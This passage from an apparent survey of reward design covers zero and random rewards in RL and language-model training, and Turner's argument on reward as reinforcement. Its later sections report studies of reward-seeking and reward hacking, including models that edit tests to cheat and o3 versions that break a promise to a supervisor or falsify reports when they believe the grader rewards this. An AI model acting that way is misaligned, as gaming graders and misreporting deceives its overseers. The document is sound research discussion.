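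In tests with simulated answers, asking as few as five questions with small sets of rewards led to better performance in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. But the questions all concern one training environment, so the method still can't learn the value of a feature that environment lacks.

Questions would also help with the zero proxy. If the robot asks Alice to choose between the proxy for A and the proxy for B, and she picks A, the posterior at β = 2 becomes 0.52 for A, 0.41 for indifference and 0.07 for B. The probability of indifference hasn't changed, because an indifferent person has to pick something. If the robot asks again and she picks A again, and the two answers are independent, the probability of indifference falls to 0.30.

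Liampas extends the questions to batches of environments that the robot encounters in use, so it can learn about new features as they appear. With questions about a single environment, his simulated robot came close to optimal after about 50 questions but never identified the reward exactly. With batches of ten environments, it identified the reward exactly after one question, although the simulated person had to answer that question separately in each environment.

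### Combining several rewards

A designer may find it easier to write a separate reward for each environment than one reward for all of them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) treat each reward as separate evidence about the same true reward and multiply the likelihoods. The robot can then learn about a feature such as lava even if it appears in only one of the environments.

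Two user studies compared designing rewards for several environments one at a time with designing for all of them together. In the first, 30 participants recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grids. The second used a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and of fragile objects. Across both studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, though. In the grids, they saw the ideal path and had to find a reward that produced it.

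Multiplying likelihoods works badly when the sources contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a person who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words and one that learns from her behaviour may assign high probability to different rewards, so that every candidate reward is very unlikely under at least one of them.

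Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates mixtures of the behaviours that the two rewards produce, in many different proportions, and looks for a single reward that explains each mixture. They prove that following any of the resulting rewards gives a true return at least as high as following the worse of the two original rewards.

How cautious the robot should be depends on what kind of mistake we expect in the rewards. Suppose one reward gives 3 for cake and 0 for toast, the other gives 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both start with dough, so if one of the two rewards is right, the robot can safely turn its flour into dough. But if each reward contains one wrong number, the person may want neither cake nor toast, and the robot should keep the flour because it can't make pasta from dough. A robot using Multitask Inverse Reward Design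 makes the dough, while one using a more cautious variant keeps the flour.

*Mavrl* (2026) combines more kinds of evidence by giving each type of human feedback its own likelihood and learning one reward, with a measure of uncertainty, from all of them. It reports better reward recovery and more robust policies on a range of benchmarks.

### Correcting the reward after training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a reward a person has written, but doesn't assume it worked in training. It trains an agent on that reward, asks people to compare the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, and changes the reward only for transitions the written reward scored too highly. This could fix Alice's bonus. A robot trained on it would wait in cell 2, she would prefer a run that delivered the parcel, and the method would lower the reward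 for waiting. However, the method needs a reference policy whose runs expose the mistake.

Another recent method, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), makes the agent learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong. It defines reward hacking by a state and action where the proxy reward is much higher than the true reward. Alice's bonus would be easy to miss under this definition, because it is only 0.2 too high on any one step and causes harm by accumulating over many steps.

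## What learning algorithms do with an all-zero reward

Inverse reward design treats Alice's all-zero reward as evidence of what she wants. Most learning algorithms are designed only to increase their return, and every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so the reward gives them no basis for choosing one. The robot's behaviour then depends on details of the algorithm, even the order in which a program lists the actions.

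### Starting estimates and tie-breaking

After each action, Q-learning shifts its estimate of that action's value towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next cell. If every estimate starts at 0 and every reward is 0, the estimates never change, so the three actions stay tied.

A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, say left, will push against the wall for ever. A program that breaks ties at random will deliver in the end. Let E₁ and E₂ be the average number of steps to delivery from cells 1 and 2. In cell 1, two of the three actions leave the robot where it is, so

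E₁ = 1 + ⅔E₁ + ⅓E₂

E₂ = 1 + ⅓E₁ + ⅓E₂

The solution is E₁ = 9 and E₂ = 6. The direct route from cell 1 takes 2 steps.

Programmers sometimes start the estimates high so that the robot tries every action. Suppose they all start at 1, γ is 0.9, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. Any move that stays inside the corridor lowers an estimate to 0.9 or less, so the robot keeps switching actions until it goes right from cell 2. Delivery ends the episode, so the estimate for that action drops straight to 0. The other estimates keep shrinking but never reach 0, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate never delivers a second parcel.

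Suppose instead that the estimates start at 1 for going right and 0 for everything else, and each update moves an estimate only halfway to its target. Every delivery halves the estimate for going right from cell 2, but it stays above 0, so this robot takes the direct route every time. The two robots behave in opposite ways although neither has received a reward.

### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The plain version changes the probability of each action taken in proportion to the return that followed. If every return is 0, the policy never changes. A robot that starts by choosing at random still needs 9 steps on average after a million runs.

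Many versions also learn the value of each state, and errors in those values can change the policy. If the estimates start at 0 for cell 1 and 1 for cell 2, the estimated gain from moving to cell 2 is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the algorithm makes that move more likely until it has corrected the estimates. *Action Guidance* (2020), which trains agents for strategy games, similarly suggests that some of its agents failed to learn because too many updates on runs with zero reward made the policy settle early on a few actions. To prevent this, it skips the update when a batch of runs contains no reward.

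### A bonus for acting randomly

Designers often add a bonus for randomness to keep a policy from settling too early. The bonus is usually measured by entropy, which is 0 when the robot is certain to take one action, and it is log 3 (about 1.10) when the robot chooses evenly among three. When the reward is always zero, this bonus is the whole objective.

The optimal policy follows from the soft value equations, which Skalse and colleagues state for any reward. With zero reward and a bonus of weight 1, the value of a cell is

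V(s) = log of the sum, over actions, of exp(γ × V(next state))

and the robot picks each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum. Suppose the bonus stops when the episode ends, so V is 0 after delivery. With γ = 0.9, the two cells have the values

V₁ = log(2 exp(0.9V₁) + exp(0.9V₂))

V₂ = log(exp(0.9V₁) + exp(0.9V₂) + 1)

where the final 1 is exp(0), the term for delivering. The solution is V₁ ≈ 9.758 and V₂ ≈ 9.285. To check it, exp(0.9V₁) is about 6,517 and exp(0.9V₂) about 4,258. The first sum is then 17,292, whose logarithm is 9.758, and the second is 10,776, whose logarithm is 9.285. Dividing each term by its sum gives the policy:

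| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| Cell 2 | 60.5% | 39.5% | 0.009% |

The robot avoids delivering parcels because delivery ends the bonus. From cell 2, it goes right about once in 10,800 tries, and it takes about 37,000 steps on average to deliver a parcel.

Reducing the bonus's weight doesn't help when the reward is zero. Halving the weight halves the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged, so a weight of 0.001 produces the same behaviour as a weight of 1. The weight matters only when the bonus is added to a nonzero reward. With the delivery reward of 1 and a bonus of weight 1, the robot still goes right from cell 2 only about once in 4,000 tries. With a weight of 0.1, it does so about a third of the time.

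If the robot kept earning the maximum bonus after delivery, every state would be worth 1.10/(1 − 0.9), or about 11. All three actions would then be equally good in both cells, and the optimal robot would choose among them evenly.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Another common addition is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which for a language model is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With zero reward, the agent does best by incurring no penalty, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. If a robot delivers promptly under the reference policy, it will still do so after training.

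When the reference policy picks actions evenly, replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus adds a constant to the reward at each step. With three actions, the KL divergence from the even policy is log 3 minus the entropy, so the constant is log 3, or about 1.10. This positive constant rewards the robot for prolonging the episode. The robot delivers after 9 steps on average with the penalty and after 37,000 with the bonus.

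### When every answer in a group scores zero

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems with a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which here means a comparison with the rest of the group:

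advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards cause no update. (Programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A KL penalty can still change the model, but only by pulling it back towards the reference.

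A reward function that encodes the task perfectly can still give a model the same training data as the all-zero reward. This happens when the model learns only from answers it has written and none of them is correct.

A model learns from a group of answers only if the group contains both right and wrong ones, and such groups are rare when the model seldom solves the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that if the model solves a problem with a small probability p, a group of G answers contains both kinds with a probability of roughly Gp. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it can learn from only about 0.8% of groups of eight.

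Such problems are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model got all eight answers wrong on 823 of 5,584 training problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports 147 such problems out of 2,000 from mathematics competitions for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Most stayed unsolved throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a whole run that failed this way, with the reward staying at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model.

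The reward curve does not show when a hard problem is about to be solved. According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), hard problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable. Until the first correct answer, any progress on such a problem has to come from what the model learns on other problems.

### Escaping from zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this obstacle using a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. A graph has a central node with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model gets a list of the links and must write out the path from the centre to the tip of a given branch. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the puzzle.

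They tried four training methods, three of which add something to help with rare rewards:

- *Dr. GRPO* is a simplified GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- *VinePPO* scores each step of an answer by having the model finish the answer several times from before and after that step, and comparing how often it succeeds.
- *Progress Rewards* does the same with a different model, the prover, writing the continuations.
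- *Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning* aims for at least one correct answer in N attempts, which should encourage variety.

All four algorithms failed on the hard graphs, although they worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. On the hard graphs, no continuation ever succeeded, so the success rate was 0 before and after every step, and VinePPO's step scores didn't help.

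Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Progress Rewards two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Close to half the steps or more now had non-zero scores, but the model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained.

Zero rewards usually leave a policy unchanged, but best-of-N-aware fine-tuning still updates it. The method lowers the probability of wrong answers, and does so more strongly the more often the model fails. On graphs of intermediate difficulty, these updates made the model repeat the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

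What worked was mixing easier graphs into the training data in equal proportion and using plain Dr. GRPO:

| Easier graphs added | Learns the hard task? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | no |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | no |
| all three kinds | yes |

On problems with two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. When the branches were two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links without searching. Neither habit helps on problems with ten long branches. It is hard to know in advance which easy problems teach the right habits, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty.

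This solution keeps the same reward function and algorithm and changes only the training problems. It needs some easier problems that the model can already solve, and the evidence for it comes from one small model and one artificial puzzle.

Newer work on mathematics supports the same conclusion. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 problems that a model had never solved and added a simpler, related subproblem to the prompt. The model then solved 78 of them at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* uses guidance from a teacher to help the model learn from problems on which all its answers fail.

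One can also change the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* gives a wrong answer up to half a point for progress, as estimated by another language model, so eight wrong answers can have eight different scores. Each answer is scored only once, so the model can't accumulate partial credit by stalling, as the robot did with Alice's bonus. But a model that never succeeds and always comes close can average 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 average of a model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. On hard problems, a version that relied on the second model's judgment without an answer key did worse than a reward based on the key.

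### Random rewards that improve a model

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an answer earns 1 or 0. Every answer then has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy is optimal, just as under the all-zero reward. But the answers in a group now usually get different scores, so GRPO does update the model.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such updates can raise test scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Training with random rewards added 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A smaller model from the same family improved more slowly. OLMo2 and Llama 3 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

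The model gained 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1%. When the chance was 0, which is the all-zero reward, the model didn't change.

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B had no such tendency for training to strengthen.

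Random rewards push each habit down as often as up, so something else must favour the common ones. Shao and colleagues proposed that this is clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that blocks further changes once a word's probability has moved more than 20% from its earlier value. If that probability was 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can then block only downward pushes, so the word becomes more likely on balance. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although the results of single runs still rose or fell by chance.

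### Memorised answers and other explanations

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Neither model did this for any problem in a newer set.

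Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that part of the improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, because before this training the model scored much better without the official chat template than with it.

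*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of Qwen models that seem to retrieve memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes much of what it sets out to show.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, while a weaker Qwen model that may have memorised the test improved much less. This suggests that memorisation isn't enough to produce the effect. The effect may still require memorisation,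 because the Llama model's sources had also seen test problems.

Their explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. For a group of G answers, of which n are correct, they calculate the average loss of useful signal as n(G − n)/G, which is small when nearly all the answers are correct. But by their definitions, this loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models. The formula may explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but it does not explain why those models improve.

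The most recent of these studies, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its development on synthetic arithmetic problems. Random rewards produced an average gain of 4.3 points in a version from the end of general pre-training, and 26.8 points in a version that had received a little further training on more carefully chosen data. Because the problems were synthetic, memorised test answers can't fully explain these gains.

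To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it writes, both kinds of model were trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The later model still gained more on average, so its advantage can't come only from writing better answers. The prompt also mattered. When the questions were replaced with random text but the instruction to solve a maths problem was kept, one model's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never passed 23%.

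These effects are erratic. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. The best runs also overstate the typical gain. In one of the experiments with stored answers, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Picking out the best run requires the correct answers, which random rewards don't provide.

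According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the cause is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, Shao and colleagues recommend testing a new reward on several model families and comparing it with a random reward. If the random reward does about as well, the improvement is not evidence that the new reward conveyed the task.

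## Whether trained agents pursue the reward they were trained on

Reward specifies a goal, but it is also the signal that a learning algorithm uses to change the agent. An analysis of optimal policies describes what an agent would do if it maximised its reward. Whether a trained agent behaves that way depends on how the signal has changed it. For example, training on random rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B a great deal, even though such rewards give a model no goal to pursue.

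### A better reward for a limited agent

If reward is partly a tool for learning, the numbers that best state the designer's goal may not be the best ones to give the agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this precise with an idea from evolution. They start from a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, and a range of environments. For a given learning agent, the optimal reward r* is

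r* = the r that maximises the average of F(life of the agent when it learns from r)

where the average is over the environments. Because the agent is part of the formula, two agents with the same fitness function can have different optimal rewards.

They tested the idea in the hungry-and-thirsty world that Booth and colleagues later gave to their experts. Fitness was the same count of steps without hunger, and each agent used Q-learning for a life of 75,000 steps. Out of 3,240 reward functions, this one produced the highest fitness:

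| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

It beat every reward that copied fitness by giving one number for steps without hunger and another for all other steps. The simplest copy, a positive number for steps without hunger and 0 otherwise, did very badly because the agent learned from it too slowly, although Q-learning would eventually find an optimal policy for that reward.

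Drinking adds nothing to fitness, yet every reward that beat the best copy of the fitness measure penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was only 0.04, and performance dropped quickly if it was larger or smaller. Agents given large penalties were seldom thirsty but ate too little. Participant P25, whose agent drank forever, had in effect set the penalty at 1.3.

In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before they contained food, and ate steadily as soon as food appeared.

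Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied agents' limits that more training can't remove. Their work addresses the optimal reward problem, the subject of Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). In one experiment, a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird knows its own position but sees a worm only when it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has looked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

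| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird that received the designer's goal as its reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. It probably kept returning to where it had found its last worm, the one place the next worm never appears. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not recently taken in its current location. This made the bird search the corridors in turn, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

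Sorg and colleagues also tested birds that could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead. A reward different from the designer's own helped birds with moderately short foresight but made no difference to those that could plan all the way to the worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs such a reward.

Alice's bonus of 0.2 for cell 2 shows the same effect in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, it ruined the behaviour of an optimal robot. For a robot that looks only one step ahead, it is ideal:

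| Steps the robot looks ahead | Delivery reward alone | With the bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivers after 4 steps on average | delivers in 2 steps |
| 2 or more | delivers in 2 steps | waits in cell 2 forever |

Without the bonus, the short-sighted robot values all the actions in cell 1 equally and picks at random. With the bonus, it goes to cell 2 for a reward of 0.2 and then to cell 3 for a reward of 1. A robot that looks two steps ahead prefers to wait once and then deliver, because 0.2 + 0.9 is more than 1. On the next step it makes the same plan, so it never delivers. A reward that suits a weak agent can therefore become harmful when someone improves the agent and keeps the reward.

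### Reward as reinforcement

All these robots and birds still try to get whatever reward they are given. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning mostly won't. A "reward optimizer", in the essay's terms, is an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The argument that training need not produce one has four steps:

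1. Reward changes an agent by making it more likely to act in similar situations as it did before the reward.
2. Early in training, what led to the reward was mostly thinking about the task, so that is what becomes stronger.
3. Real training explores too little for the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy to apply.
4. An agent that has come to care about the task and understands its own training will avoid changes that would make it care about reward instead.

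The first step describes policy-gradient methods fairly well, and the policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. A robot that is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more likely to do so again. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In later notes on the essay, Turner withdraws the claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, and limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world.

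The second step is a guess about what goes on inside a network. Turner supports it by arguing that nobody expects the robot to start caring about blue walls just because it was rewarded in a blue room, so there is no reason to expect it to start caring about reward. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because changing the room breaks the link between blue walls and reward, but no change can separate reward from itself.

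Suppose a button somewhere in the building gives the robot a reward of 10 each time it presses it. At γ = 0.9, pressing it forever yields a discounted return of 100, so an optimal robot would press the button and ignore the parcels. Value iteration would find this policy because it considers every action in every state. A robot that learns by experience has to reach the button first. If that takes five unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.01, the robot will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. Turner adds that an agent that tried everything in the physical world would soon destroy itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would take control of its reward signal unless the reward were something like a constant, but Turner doubts that practical training resembles AIXI.

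The fourth step needs a capable agent. If a robot wants clean floors and realises that pressing the button would turn it into one that wants to press buttons, it has a reason to avoid the button. Turner suggests that many people avoid addictive drugs for the same reason. He accepts that agents may come to care about reward to some extent, and that some algorithms may produce agents that care only about reward.

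An earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, drew a more modest distinction, which Turner summarises as follows: training uses the reward to optimise an agent, but the resulting agent need not be optimising for the reward. Turner goes further and says that a reward function does not encode a goal and is better understood as a reinforcement schedule. One can accept the distinction without this extra claim. A designer who writes "1 for each delivery" is still trying to convey a task, whatever the algorithm does with the number.

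### The objection from selection

A commenter on Turner's essay agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but objected that training searches for policies that earn a lot of reward. If an agent understands the world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour agents that choose this way.

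Turner had answered a simpler version of this in his essay. Selecting agents for reward also selects them for everything that correlates with reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red goal, training favours reaching goals and reaching red objects just as strongly. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive success as such.

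The answer works only if the task and the reward always coincide in training. The commenter considered that an extremely strong condition, because real rewards contain mistakes. Suppose the program that scores a model's answers, its grader, is wrong on one problem in 20. A policy that aims at the correct answer earns 0.95 on average, and one that aims at the grader's approval earns 1. Let p be the probability that the model uses the second policy. In a standard model of selection, the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), rise in proportion to the difference in reward:

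change in log-odds = 0.05 × amount of training

If p starts at one in a million, its log-odds start at −13.8. They reach 0, where the two policies are equally likely, after 13.8/0.05 = 276 units of training. If the grader never makes a mistake, the difference is 0 and p does not change. If the model's reasoning never involves the grader, p is 0 and training has no such reasoning to reinforce.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how often a model thinks about reward to begin with and how much it gains by doing so. Turner's essay left open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about reward functions, graders and benchmarks, so p, the probability that it thinks about reward, is unlikely to start at 0. The order of events also matters, because an agent that already cared about the task, and was clever enough to protect that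 goal, might never learn to exploit the difference between the task and the reward.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin.

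Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since an optimal policy would collect the coin wherever it was. The corridor robot failed in the same way. It had learned to go right, and it hit a wall when the delivery point moved.

The coin experiment supports Turner to some extent. The agent passed up reward it could have had, because training had strengthened a habit that went along with reward. But this agent had no idea that it was receiving rewards, so the experiment says little about a model that does. A moved coin also can't separate an agent that wants coins from one that wants reward, because both would go and get it. A different change is needed for that. Here are three trained robots that behave identically in the original corridor:

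| What the robot pursues | The delivery point moves | The scoring program starts to reward something else |
|---|---|---|
| Going right | goes right and fails | still goes right |
| Deliveries | delivers | still delivers |
| Reward | delivers | does whatever now earns reward, if it knows about the change |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran the last column's test on language models. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

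*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers faking its test results but does the work properly because it decides that a grader would probably notice.

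Capable models often recognise that they are being tested when a prompt tells them what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models on thousands of invented memos, articles and forum threads that described the grader's preferences as fact. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the models had no such behaviour to copy.

If the documents describe only the grader, the result is ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Each set of documents therefore gave a second party the opposite preference. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users wanted ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

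gap = log-odds of comprehensions when the grader wants them − log-odds when users want them

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The other parties were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already had this leaning, and the training had worked least well for the version meant to please users.

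They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each other party grew during training, while their preferences among those other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, and the last column converts the difference to log-odds:

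| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The belief that honesty would earn reward changed its behaviour, and had much less effect on the early version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

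Training that leads to reward hacking seems to have the same effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding problems by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

There is also some evidence that thinking about the grader increases reward, which the selection argument requires. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 received less reward in training when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

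These results count against a general claim that trained models don't pursue reward, but they come from a single training run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. Training on documents might also change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so if the method finds no effect in a new model, the method may have failed.

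This makes the one attempt at replication hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or perhaps the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. Either way, nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning generally makes language models seek reward.

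The o3 results also don't show why a model sides with its grader. It might pursue approval for its own sake, or it might have another goal and seek approval to avoid being changed. The definition covers both cases, but the two models could behave very differently once nobody is grading them.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model trained on one task can learn a habit that suits that task. If it is trained on thousands of different tasks, working out what the grader rewards may help on all of them. *Physics of RL* describes this idea with a simple mathematical model. In it, training strengthens either reward-seeking or habits specific to one environment, and what the trained model learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

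Suppose a developer spreads a fixed amount of training evenly over 101 environments, and progress in reward-seeking carries over from each environment to every other at a tenth of its strength. A habit that works in only one environment gets 1/101 of the practice, or about 1%. Reward-seeking gets

(1 + 100 × 0.1)/101 = 0.11

or about 11% of the practice it would get if all the training took place in one environment. Both learn more slowly there than with a single environment, but the habit loses far more.

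In simulations of the full model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail over the specific habits. This holds only if reward-seeking brings some advantage on average and carries over at least as well as those habits. The post describes these assumptions as possibly unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. A reader commented that skills such as arithmetic also carry over well but aren't a form of reward-seeking, so varied training doesn't favour reward-seeking alone.

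Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several kinds of training. Like the simpler model, it predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This explains how reward-seeking could spread, but researchers still have to measure how common it becomes in a particular model.

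Even if training favours something like reward-seeking, the resulting agent may not maximise the return in the designer's formula. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that training could favour equally. For instance, an agent might want reward for the whole episode, or only the return that follows a single action. According to the post, there is no special reason to expect the first, and real systems probably won't have any of these motivations in a pure form.

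### When the optimal policy predicts behaviour

An optimal policy predicts behaviour best when the agent calculates its actions from the reward. A program that solves Bellman's equation for the corridor will find the loophole in Alice's bonus at once. It will also find the loopholes in a new building if it has a map.

For an agent that learns by trial and error, much depends on whether a series of small improvements leads to the optimal policy. With Alice's bonus at γ = 0.9, a robot in cell 2 that delivers at once has a return of 1. If it waits with probability q on each step, its return is

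(1 − 0.8q)/(1 − 0.9q)

The return is 1.01 for q = 0.1, 1.09 for q = 0.5 and 2 for q = 1. Because every increase in waiting raises the return, ordinary training can gradually produce a robot that never delivers, even if the robot has no goal of getting reward and no concept of it. The bicycle that circled its goal and the agent that stayed on top of the ladder probably developed their behaviour through similar gradual changes. The button that requires five unusual actions is different because the robot gains nothing until it has taken all five.

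A badly designed reward can reinforce bad behaviour even in an agent that does not maximise reward, and looking for the optimal policies is an easy way to discover what that behaviour might be. This is a reason not to follow Turner's advice to stop worrying about whether a reward would be safe to maximise. The search can still miss problems, since the agent trained on the coin reward learned the wrong thing even though the reward had no loophole.

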